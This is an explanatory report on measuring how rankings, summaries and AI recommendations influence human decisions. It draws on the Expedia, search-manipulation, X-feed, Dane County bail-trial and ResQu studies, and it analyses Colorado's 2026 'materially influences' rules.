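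With Expedia's usual order, hotels near the top also got more bookings *per click*, because the ranking had put suitable hotels there. An analyst who had only these records would have attributed some of this to position. Earlier studies without a random order estimated the effect of position at up to $35. Ursu's dissertation estimated it at $2.64 on average, and the later journal version of *The Power of Rankings* lowered this to $1.92.

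Expedia also reserved certain positions in its list, such as the fifth, for advertisements offering an unnamed hotel at a discount. An advertisement pushed the next hotel down one position without changing its rank among the hotels. Customers clicked on that hotel less often, which suggests that people find it a chore to look further down the list and don't just take a low position as a sign of poor quality.

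Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and included an unusually large number that ended in a booking, so the results may not hold for people who glanced at the list and left. But if recruiters behave like Expedia's customers, a recruiter who opens the first 20 of 100 applications may judge those 20 quite fairly, but the order will already have determined which 20 get opened.

### Search results and votes

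In 2015, the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates, chose one, used a mock search engine and then chose again. Everyone could open the same web pages, but some people saw the pages favouring one candidate at the top of the results.

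In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig agrees that the effect exists but argues that the headline figures greatly exaggerate it. In the first experiment, 34 people saw a ranking that favoured candidate A, and A's votes among them rose from 8 to 22. Another 34 saw a ranking that favoured B, and B's votes among them rose from 23 to 24. Epstein and Robertson added the two gains and divided by the 31 votes that the favoured candidates had started with, which gives 48%. This correctly measures the increase in the favoured candidates' votes, but readers can easily mistake it for the proportion of people who changed their minds. The net gain was 15 votes among 68 people, or 22%.

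The participants in that experiment were Americans choosing between two Australian politicians they barely knew. Another study took place in India just before a real election, with voters who knew the three candidates. The favoured candidates gained 29 votes in a group of 709, 16 in a group of 688 and 32 in a group of 753, so the ranking moved between 2% and 4% of each group. Epstein and Robertson's measure gives 10.6% for the same data. The 20% figure came from also leaving out people who started with the favoured candidate and then moved away. Epstein and Robertson also reported an 80% shift in one subgroup, which Zweig attributes to testing many subgroups and picking the highest result.

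Even 2% could decide a close election, but that figure does not apply to a whole electorate. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* points out that not every voter uses a search engine to learn about candidates, and that the researchers assumed the same effect on every undecided voter.

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment with the 2015 British election. Across three experiments, 3,600 people from 39 countries could view the same 30 search results on five pages. With a biased order and no warning, votes for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%. If half the participants had supported that candidate at the start, this rise would bring support to about 70%. A warning that the order was biased reduced the rise to 22.1%, and labels showing which candidate each result favoured reduced it to 13.8%.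 The effect disappeared only when the results alternated between the candidates.

*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports that, in one experiment from the 2015 research, the 8.6% of participants who noticed the bias without a warning shifted further in the direction of the bias, on average, than the others. An owner who relies on staff to notice and correct for a skewed ranking may therefore be too optimistic.

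A later experiment found no effect of order. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) gave 364 people ten search results on a question such as whether zoos should exist, with five results on each side. In the most biased version, all five results for one side came first. About 70% of participants changed their opinion after searching, but the average size of the change did not differ significantly between more and less biased orders. A statistical comparison favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by about 8.6 to 1. But the main test ignored the direction of each change, so it could have missed an order that pushed people towards one side without increasing the average size of the change.

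The results of the two experiments may be compatible. One spread 30 results over five pages, so anyone who stopped after two pages of a biased ranking had seen only one side. The other put ten results on one page, so people could see titles from both sides at once, and even the lower results got clicks from about 15% of participants. Draws and colleagues found some evidence that people adopted the majority view among the results they read. As with the hotels, order may matter mostly because it determines what people look at.

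### Rearranging a social media feed

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of reordering people's own feeds on X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US election campaign. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model. The model scored political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts that contained at least four of them. After three days without changes, the extension reordered some participants' feeds for a week.

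One experiment moved flagged posts far down participants' feeds. "We didn't remove anything," a team member told Northeastern University. Participants could still reach the posts by scrolling far enough, but few did, and exposure fell by 91% compared with the control group. By the end, participants' feelings towards supporters of the other party were 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group's, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

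In the other experiment, the extension added flagged posts higher up, and feelings became 2.48 degrees colder. Those posts came from other participants' feeds, so both the order and the available posts changed, which makes the first experiment a cleaner test of prioritisation.

Two degrees is a small change for one person, although Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of growing hostility between American parties. Moving flagged posts down also made people less angry and less sad while they used the feed, but neither effect was detectable in the survey afterwards. The changes had no measurable effect on how often people shared or liked posts, and 74% of participants noticed no impact on their experience. A company that tracked only engagement and complaints would probably have missed the effect.

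Piccardi and colleagues cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election in which showing the newest posts first had no detectable effect on polarisation. Those experiments sorted all posts by date, whereas the extension picked out the posts that seemed most likely to affect hostility.

### The same facts in different words

In the best-known framing experiment, from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds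 chance that all 600 would.

| Description | Chose the certain result | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

Changing the wording moved 50% of the choices. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people and found an effect roughly half as large. Researchers still disagree about the reason. The psychologist David Mandel found that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, and that the effect disappeared when the descriptions gave exact numbers. If he is right, the two original descriptions did not give readers quite the same information. Others have since reported that the effect persists after such clarifications.

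Descriptions written by software can differ in the same way. A language model that summarises each finalist's application for a recruiter could accurately describe one year spent managing four people as either "has led a team" or "limited management experience". It could also leave out a qualification, which the recruiter would miss unless they opened the full application. Some laws exempt tools that only summarise, but a summary can select which facts the recruiter sees, much as a shortlist selects candidates.

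Experiments have shown that text from a language model can change people's opinions. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set to argue for one side. They wrote more in favour of that side and leaned towards it in a survey afterwards. In later experiments on other issues, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found that biased suggestions for completing sentences caused a similar shift. Warning people about the bias did not reduce the shift, unlike the warnings about search results.

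These assistants were biased on purpose, so the experiments are better evidence of potential influence than of actual influence. A company that wants to know how much its own summaries affect its decisions would have to test those summaries.

### Experiments that detect order and wording

Ordinary records help little with this, because changing the order or description of the options removes no option and breaks no rule. A log of the tax inspectors' work would list 50 returns and the checklist items that settled each one, so an auditor could conclude that rules accounted for 100% of the decisions. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* describes a related problem with online content that appears briefly, influences someone and disappears without leaving a record. An organisation can start by saving the order and exact text that each person saw, but it also needs to compare what that person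 did with what they would have done otherwise.

For lists, the organisation can make that comparison by shuffling the order for a fraction of users and checking whether the same options do better near the top. If a complete shuffle would be too disruptive, it can swap only neighbouring items, although that measures only the effect of moving one place. It should record which options people opened as well as which they chose, because Ursu's result depended on separating the two.

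For a queue, staff can spend some of their time on cases chosen at random from those they would not otherwise open. Suppose inspectors draw 100 of the 950 unopened tax returns and find serious errors in eight. The best estimate is that 76 of the 950 contain such errors, but because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 145. A future model can also be trained on the sampled cases, which the current one ranked too low to be opened. To measure how having a case opened affects people, an analyst can compare cases just above and just below the cut-off, because the 50th and 51st cases usually have almost the same score.

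Braun and colleagues used another test to find out what moved people up Rotterdam's list. They made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both with the city's model. Any difference between a person's two scores had to come from the change of gender. The test requires no new investigations, but it shows only how the model orders people. A separate test is needed to find out what staff then do with that order.

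**Swapping summaries** can measure the effect of framing. Two reviewers independently decide the same case after reading different summaries of it, perhaps one by a language model and one by a person. Reviewers also disagree for other reasons, so the experiment also needs pairs who read the same summary. If reviewers disagree in 18% of cases with different summaries and 12% with the same one, the wording appears to account for 6 percentage points. With 200 pairs in each group, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way, so the wording might have no effect. With 1,000 pairs in each group, the margin would be about 3 points.

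When the software both orders and describes the options, an experiment can add one feature at a time. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes an experiment that tested whether a biased answer box, which answers the query directly, increased the effect of search results with the same bias. A company could test a ranked list with and without summaries.

**Blind review** tests the whole display at once. A second reviewer decides a sample of past cases from the complete files, in random order and without scores or summaries. Here too, some disagreements will come from the change of reviewer, so a third person should decide the same cases with the original display. The sample must also include cases that nobody opened the first time. If a company reviewed only the applications its recruiter had read, it could find perfect agreement and still miss a better applicant ranked 80th.

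### When the effect is small

Order should matter little when people have time to examine every option, or when there are few enough to see at once. Wording and order probably have less effect on people who already know the subject, as the gap between the American and Indian voters suggests. Telling people what to look for may help, but the experiments with warnings had mixed results.

Hand-written rules, like the 40 in the hiring example, can be immune to how the options are ordered or described, because neither a new order nor an adjective in a summary can add a point to anyone's total. This depends on how the software handles ties. The example has none, but real rules often give whole points, so ties can occur, and a program may keep the first applicant it finds with the highest total. With such a program, if two finalists tie for first place in 10% of vacancies, the module's order decides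 those jobs.

The rules are also less independent than they look if a learned component fills in the facts they use. Suppose a language model reads each application and records whether the person has a certificate that is worth two points. If the model overlooks the certificate because the applicant used an unfamiliar name for it, the rule will correctly give zero points based on the model's record. The log will show a hand-written rule working as intended, and an auditor would find the mistake only by going back to the application.

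## How much does a learned recommendation move a person who has the last word?

In many hybrid systems, a person makes the final decision instead of a set of rules. A tool recommends refusing a loan or interviewing a candidate, and a member of staff accepts or overrides the recommendation. Neither the number of overrides nor the number of acceptances measures the tool's influence, because staff would have made many of the same decisions without it. The system's owner may still cite the overrides as evidence that people are in charge, and a critic may cite the much larger number of acceptances as evidence that they are not.

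### Agreement and influence

Suppose a lender's reviewers agree with a tool in 90% of yes-or-no decisions, but would have agreed with it in 85% without seeing its recommendations. The recommendations then changed at least 5% of decisions, not 90%.

The true figure could be higher because 5% is a net change. Some reviewers may move towards the tool's recommendation while others move away from it, perhaps because they distrust the tool or because the recommendation makes them look at a case again. Reviewers working without the tool disagree with its recommendation in 15% of cases, so at most 15% of decisions can have moved towards it. Reviewers working with the tool disagree in 10% of cases, so at most 10% can have moved away. The tool therefore changed between 5% and 25% of decisions.

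The lender's records contain the 90% but not the 85%, and the 90% alone shows almost nothing about how much the recommendations influence reviewers. If reviewers approve nine applications in ten, a tool that recommends approving everyone will match their decisions 90% of the time even if nobody reads its output. The lender can measure the 85% by asking reviewers for a judgement before showing them the recommendation, or by withholding the recommendation in randomly chosen cases.

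### Weight of advice

When people estimate a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a recruiter gives an applicant 60 points, sees that a tool recommends 80 and settles on 68, the recruiter has moved 8 of the 20 points toward the recommendation, which is a weight of 0.4. The weight is 0 if the recruiter ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

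In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) asked 69 people to act as city managers and forecast figures such as the number of applications for a grant. Participants made a first forecast, saw a recommendation and then made a final forecast. The recommendation was labeled as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

| Label on the advice | Average of individual weights | One weight fitted to all forecasts |
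|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The city's AI has the least influence by one calculation and the most by the other. The fitted weight depends more on forecasts where the advice was far from the first estimate. Suppose someone moves 1 point towards advice that is 10 points away, and 70 points towards advice that is 100 points away. The two weights are 0.1 and 0.7, which average 0.4, but the single weight that best fits both moves is 0.69. The higher fitted weights in the experiment suggest that people moved a larger share of the way towards the advice when the gap was large.

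The differences between the labels are too uncertain to support a ranking. The fitted weight of 0.65 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.79, and each label came with different tasks. The researchers prepared all the numbers in advance, so the results measure how people responded to those numbers and labels, not to a working AI system. Every group received advice, so some of the movement may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

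The formula fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. It is also unreliable when the two are close. If the recruiter starts at 60, the tool recommends 61 and the recruiter settles on 65, the weight is 5. When calculating individual weights, Liu and Sinchaisri left out cases where the gap was less than five units and counted any weight above 1 as 1. But advice that matches the first estimate can still affect what the recruiter does. A recruiter who is unsure about 60 might reread the application if the tool gave no advice, but not if it also says 60.

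Whether advice changes a decision depends on the pass mark as well as the weight, so a weight of 0.4 does not mean that advice changes 40% of decisions. The recruiter who raises an applicant's score from 60 to 68 will now interview the applicant if the pass mark is 65, but not if it is 70.

The weight also doesn't limit how far advice can move someone. Suppose a recruiter starts at 60 and the tool's designer wants them to finish at 70. If the designer knows that the weight is 0.4, the tool can recommend 85, because 40% of the 25-point gap is 10 points. Liu and Sinchaisri derive a general version of this correction for an adviser who can predict how people will combine its advice with other sources. The correction would stop working if people gave less weight to advice that seemed extreme.

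Advice also has no effect unless people see it. In another part of the experiment, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's recommendation. They saw it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code but only 25% with a ten-character code, and 20 of the 69 never saw it. If staff open a tool's advice in half of cases and give it a weight of 0.4 when they do, their decisions move on average about a fifth of the way from their initial judgments to the advice.

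### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score for people who have been arrested and are waiting for their case to be decided. It rates the risk that someone will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. The score uses the person's age and criminal history, with weights based on past data. A second formula, which reflects local policy and resources, turns the scores into a recommendation for either a *signature bond*, where the person only signs a promise to return to court, or *cash bail*, where they must deposit money to be released. The recommendation comes from a hybrid system, and the court is free to ignore it.

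Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. In even-numbered cases only, court staff gave the judicial officer, known locally as a commissioner, a printout of the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them.

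In the interim data, the commissioner gave signature bonds to 705 of the 943 people without a printout and 705 of the 948 with one, or about 75% in each group. Imai and colleagues found that the score had "little overall impact" on decisions.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the recommendation. This was possible for both groups because staff calculated the score even when the commissioner would not see it.

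| Recommendation | Decision | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| **Total agreement** | | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

In the second group, the commissioner's decisions matched the tool's recommendations three-quarters of the time, but the comparison shows that most of this agreement would have occurred without the printout. The best estimate is that the printout moved at least 5.6% of decisions towards the recommendation, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Some of these decisions became stricter and others more lenient, so the total number of signature bonds barely changed, and comparing only the totals would have missed the effect.

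It is harder to tell whether the printout improved decisions. If someone gets cash bail, nobody can observe what they would have done after a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this with the random assignment, which should make the proportion of people who would stay out of trouble after a signature bond the same in each group. Each of those people gets either a signature bond or unnecessary cash bail, and researchers can count the ones who get a signature bond. If their proportion is higher in one group, the proportion who get unnecessary cash bail must be lower by the same amount.

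In Imai and colleagues' data, 53.1% of people with a printout got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 52.4% of those without one, so unnecessary cash bail fell by about 0.7 points. Signature bonds followed by a new crime also fell, from 22.4% to 21.3%. In total, wrong decisions fell by about 1.7 points, but the margin of error is about 7 points, so the printout might have made decisions somewhat better or worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement, and they found that following every recommendation automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than leaving the decisions to the commissioner.

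*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results for the whole trial. Decisions shifted modestly towards the recommendations, and the shifts were larger for some people. Among those with a score of 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of people in the printout group and 27% of the others committed a new crime, and there was no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Danser and colleagues suggest that the score did not separate risky people from safe ones well, and that bail deterred only about 5% of those arrested. A tool can therefore change who has to pay for their release without changing the outcomes that the payments are meant to affect.

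The trial measured the influence of the whole printout, which included facts about criminal history as well as the learned score. The prosecution and defence lawyers also saw the printout, so some of its effect may have come through their arguments. The measured effect would be too small if the commissioner learned from the printouts which facts raised a score and then applied that knowledge to cases without a printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume this did not happen, and cite some evidence.

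### The human share of the information

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the person's contribution instead of the tool's. They define human responsibility as the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when someone knows everything the automated part did. For a tool that gives a recommendation to a person who then decides, the formula is

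responsibility = *H*(decision | recommendation) ÷ *H*(decision)

where *H* is entropy, as before. Suppose a tool recommends refusing half of all applications, and a reviewer follows nine in ten recommendations of each kind. The decision has an entropy of 1 bit, and 0.47 bits remain once the recommendation is known, so the reviewer's responsibility is 47%. It would be zero if the reviewer followed every recommendation, and also if the reviewer always did the opposite, because the recommendation would still determine the decision.

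Responsibility in this sense is causal and does not measure blame or skill. A reviewer who ignored the tool and tossed a coin would have 100% responsibility.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to fire to a human operator. They assume that the operator and the machine observe different signs of what an object is, that both weigh mistakes in the same way, and that the operator makes the best use of the machine's classification. The result depends mainly on each one's *sensitivity*, or ability to tell targets from other objects, which is measured as the distance between the average readings for the two kinds of object, in standard deviations. If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the operator's responsibility falls below 20%, even though the operator makes every final decision.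 If it is more than three times the operator's, the operator's responsibility is close to zero.

The model gives the same result whether the machine waits for the operator's approval or fires unless the operator stops it, as long as there is no time pressure. The operator's responsibility rises if the operator and the designers disagree about how serious mistakes are, because a rational operator would rely less on a machine designed around different priorities. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, a large disagreement raises the operator's responsibility from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

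Like mutual information, the formula measures association, so a person who works independently but reaches the same conclusions as a tool will appear to add little. The Dane County data in the table above show this weakness. The formula gives the commissioner a responsibility of 83% with the printout and 91% without it, although without the printout the commissioner never saw the recommendation and it could not have influenced the decision. The 8-point difference is a better indication of how much the printout reduced the commissioner's share.

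### Do people know how much they contribute?

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a laboratory test, with 60 students, of whether people behave as the model predicts. The students acted as factory inspectors and had to reject defective items. Defective items were usually longer than sound ones, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed a classification system's output for each item. Every student worked with a weak system and a strong one, and half the students had an easier visual task, which in effect gave them better eyesight.

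| Student's own ability | System | Responsibility predicted by the model | Responsibility measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The model's predictions were fairly close except when weak students had a strong system. Those students should have followed the light almost every time, but they overrated their own ability and often overrode it, and they did worse than if they had ignored the items and obeyed the light. A high human share of responsibility can therefore be a sign of bad decisions. A second experiment with 30 students found nearly the same gap between predicted responsibility (12%) and measured responsibility (43%).

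The students also rated how much they had relied on the system and how much it had contributed. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with their measured responsibility. The ratings reflected what students actually did, including when they did more than the model recommended. Because the ratings were on a seven-point scale, they show that students knew when they were contributing more or less, but not that they could have put a percentage on it. The ratings also seemed to depend more on how good students thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed, which could mislead people who misjudge a tool's quality.

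These students made 100 decisions with each system and got feedback after every one. A recruiter may never learn how a rejected applicant would have performed, so may have a less accurate sense than they did of who is deciding.

### Advice from language models

Advice from a language model usually comes in a conversation, which makes its influence harder to measure. The same model may give different advice to different people, and what it writes depends on what they have told it.

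*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how much money to give to charity. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the full £97 in all 20 trials. Yet the donations of people who had talked to the model did not differ from those of people who had talked to a human adviser or to nobody. A model's behaviour when tested alone can therefore be a poor guide to how it will affect the people who use it.

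Language models may have more effect on how people explain a decision than on the decision itself. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed a dilemma with a chatbot and wrote advice about it. Their advice resembled the chatbot's messages, but some resemblance was inevitable because both were about the same dilemma. The study therefore compared the advice with messages from another participant's conversation with the same model about that dilemma. The advice was closer to the participant's own conversation, which suggests that people picked up language from the chatbot. However, some of the resemblance could have come from the chatbot repeating the participant's ideas.

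An employer could separate these directions by asking a recruiter to write a short assessment before opening the chatbot and another afterwards. Ideas that appear in the chatbot's messages and the second assessment, but not in the first, are more likely to have come from the model. A group that writes two assessments without a chatbot would show how much people change their minds anyway.

### When reviewers stop forming their own view

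These measurements describe people at a particular time. A reviewer who starts by checking each case carefully may come to rely on a tool that is usually right. A larger workload can lead even a reviewer who still distrusts the tool to rely on it.

Suppose reviewers examine every file and override a tool's recommendation in 15% of cases. Their caseload then triples, so they examine one file in three and accept the recommendation in the rest. The override rate falls to 5%. The tool has not changed, but its owner could easily present the fall as evidence that it has become more accurate.

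The tool now changes 10% of decisions, because reviewers no longer examine two-thirds of its recommendations and would have overridden 15% of those. Its potential influence is much greater. If a faulty update reversed every recommendation, two-thirds of them would take effect without review. The 10% is small only because the tool usually recommends what careful reviewers would have decided.

Repeating a randomised trial can reveal such a change, but the comparison group may change too. For example, reviewers might at first agree with a tool in 90% of cases when they see its recommendations and 85% when they do not, and two years later in 96% and 92%. If the cases and the tool are the same, reviewers have probably learned to reach the tool's conclusions on their own. The gap has therefore shrunk from 5 points to 4, even though agreement with the tool's recommendations in view is now 11 points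 above the original 85%. The lender can detect this by keeping the original measurements and by giving the same cases to new reviewers who have never used the tool. Douer and Meyer similarly advise recalculating their measure when behaviour is changing, because the model assumes stable behaviour.

Asking people for a first judgement before showing them the recommendation can help keep them in the habit of forming one, but only if they have time to do it properly. A recruiter with two minutes per application may enter 50 for everyone and then adopt the tool's score. The weight of advice would then be close to 1, which would at least reveal the problem. If the recruiter learns to guess the tool's score, first estimates will nearly match the advice, leaving little or no difference for the formula to measure.

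A more direct check is to insert test cases with deliberately wrong recommendations. The owner needs to know the correct answers and make sure that the resulting decisions never affect anyone. If reviewers accept 120 of 200 wrong recommendations, they would probably accept about 60% of similar errors in real cases. The test cases should look like ordinary ones and arrive during an ordinary working day, since reviewers may catch more errors than usual if they know they are being tested or have an unusually light workload.

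## How do laws test whether an automated output materially influenced a decision?

Withholding a tool's recommendation in randomly chosen cases can show how many decisions the tool changes, but not which ones. Laws on automated decisions usually apply case by case, so an employer's legal duties may depend on whether software affected a particular applicant's rejection.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains one of the most detailed tests. It covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential government services. If an automated output "materially influences" a decision that goes against someone, the organisation must explain within 30 days what role the technology played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human review the decision.

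### Colorado's definition

To materially influence a decision, an output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in it, meaning more than a trivial one. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

The second condition leaves some doubt about whether the result must change or only the process. A ranking that puts applications in a different order alters how a recruiter decides, even if the same person gets the job. The natural test for a changed result is an ablation of the individual case, while a description of the process would be enough to show that the process changed.

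Colorado's previous AI law, which never took effect, set a lower threshold. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explains that the law applied to any "substantial factor", which only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering it. A fraud model that gives everyone the same harmless score would probably have met this test, because a higher score could lead to a refusal. It is less clear that the model meets the new definition, since its output has never changed a decision.

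The new law applies whether or not a component is learned. Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* points out that the law covers technology that "uses computation to generate output" from personal data, including many tools that employers used long before the recent growth of AI. In the hiring example, the regulated technology therefore includes the 40 rules as well as the module. The company could not defend itself by saying that the system is mostly rule-based, because no person intervenes and the system's output is the decision.

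The definition is harder to apply if a recruiter, instead of the 40 rules, picks from the module's shortlist. The module removes 95 of the 100 applicants, but at most one of those 95 could have got the job. To find out which rejection the module caused, if any, the recruiter would have to consider all 100 applications, so the company would need to keep the complete list.

### Two meanings of "trivial"

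The law lets Colorado's Attorney General clarify the definition through rules. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) offered two possible standards. Under Standard 1, a factor is trivial only if it has a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome, and it does not become trivial just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor may be trivial if other relevant factors, independent of the output, played a "significantly larger role".

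Suppose a lender finds that hiding a tool's score from its reviewers changes 5% of their decisions, while hiding applicants' bank statements changes 40%. The score would probably count under Standard 1, since 5% is hard to call trifling. Under Standard 2, the lender could argue that the law does not apply because the bank statements played a significantly larger role.

Testing Standard 1 requires ablating only the output, although someone still has to decide how small an effect is trifling. Testing Standard 2 also requires ablating the other information, and the result depends on how the lender groups it. If an applicant's file contains ten documents, hiding any one of them might change 3% of decisions, while hiding all ten might change 60%. A score with an effect between those two figures would be the largest single factor if each document counted separately, but not if the whole file counted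 as one factor.

According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, organisations could more easily escape the law under Standard 2. SIFMA (2026), which represents the US securities industry, supported that standard and asked the department to recognise that "automated out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision.

Whether an automated output materially influenced a decision depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a lender's software approves 800 of 1,000 applications and sends the other 200 to staff, who refuse 60. If staff would otherwise have reviewed all 1,000, they would probably have refused those 60 anyway. If the lender would otherwise have approved everyone, the 60 refusals were possible only because the software sent those applications to staff. The lender could have staff review a random sample of the 800 to find out whether the software approves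 applications that staff would refuse.

### Is agreement evidence of influence?

Both August standards contained the same presumption. It applied to outputs that limit the options, set a threshold, or produce a ranking, score, recommendation or similar inference. The department would presume material influence if three conditions held:

- the output concerned the person in question
- the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or the software used it to screen the information that the decision-maker saw
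- the outcome was consistent with it

The organisation could then rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, it could show, for example, that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. Under Standard 2, it could show that the decision-maker understood the subject, had authority to decide and had examined substantial other information that supported the outcome.

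A good decision often satisfies both the presumption and this second kind of rebuttal. Suppose a recruiter reads a strong application with a high score and invites the applicant to an interview. The invitation is consistent with both the score and the application, but that doesn't show what the recruiter would have done without the score.

Crenshaw (2026), writing to the department for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, reported that its interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2 but kept agreement between reviewer and tool as part of the presumption. Crenshaw objected that this "conflates correlation with causation" because a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as a tool on independent grounds would still trigger the presumption. Crenshaw argued that the rule therefore "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it".

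The objection is right that agreement alone does not show influence. In the earlier lending example, reviewers agreed with a tool in 90 of every 100 decisions, but would have decided only 5 to 15 of those differently without it. The presumption would cover all 90, including at least 75 that the tool did not change. It would also miss any case in which a reviewer rejected someone because they distrusted a favourable recommendation.

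But a presumption can be useful without being right most of the time. A rejected applicant has no access to the score, the reviewer's notes or any decisions made without the tool, while the employer can collect all of them. So although agreement is a poor measure of influence, it is a reasonable way to decide when the employer must produce evidence. The Colorado law explicitly allows the Attorney General to adopt presumptions. A mistaken presumption mainly leads to extra notices and reviews of decisions, since it does not establish that anyone discriminated.

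Crenshaw proposed replacing the agreement condition with facts about the reviewer, such as whether they have authority, understand the subject and independently review other information. These facts are easier to document than influence, but they do not measure it. In the Dane County trial, the commissioner had the authority and expertise to ignore the risk score, yet the best estimate was that the printout moved at least 5.6% of decisions towards its recommendation.

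The Electronic Privacy Information Center had the opposite concern. It submitted comments with two other advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, on the day of the public hearing in October. It called the proposed rules a positive step, but its lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of them would let organisations "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

### Fixed "if-then" tools

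The Chamber also asked Colorado to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria chosen by people, such as eligibility thresholds and "if-then" cut-offs, arguing that these tools "exercise no discretion of their own". The court in the Workday case drew a similar line when it excluded applicants whom the software had sorted only by the employer's criteria.

A fixed rule can still use a learned score. In the phone company's discount scheme, a manager could have chosen both the age limit and the churn threshold, leaving the software no discretion in applying them, but the learned score would still determine which of the younger customers get the discount. An exemption based only on the rule's form would therefore cover the main way the model influences decisions. A law could avoid this by exempting a rule only if none of its inputs comes from a model.

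The August version of Standard 1 dealt with cut-offs case by case. An employer could rebut the presumption by showing that it had decided on another documented and consistently applied ground, "such as a GPA cut-off" (a minimum average grade). If the employer rejects everyone below a certain grade, the model's score cannot change the outcome for an applicant below it. To prove this, the employer needs the applicant's grade, a dated copy of the rule and evidence that it rejected everyone else below the cut-off.

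### The rules adopted in November

Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. They were not yet final in early December, and a court had put enforcement on hold in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. The hold lasts until two weeks after the judge issues a decision.

As Staney quotes the adopted text, an employer triggers the presumption by reviewing an AI output, such as a score or ranking, before or during the decision. The quoted trigger does not mention agreement, and the text lists a decision "not consistent with the ADMT output" (ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology) as evidence against material influence. If agreement is no longer a condition, the presumption is wider than before. In the lending example, it would cover all 100 decisions, not just the 90 that agreed with the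 output, although the lender could use the disagreement to rebut it in the other 10.

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the first person on a ranked list.

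The kinds of rebuttal evidence in the August proposals and the adopted rules differ greatly in how much they reveal about influence:

| Evidence | What it supports | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer recorded the same decision before seeing the output | The output did not change the decision | An earlier screening stage affected which cases the reviewer saw |
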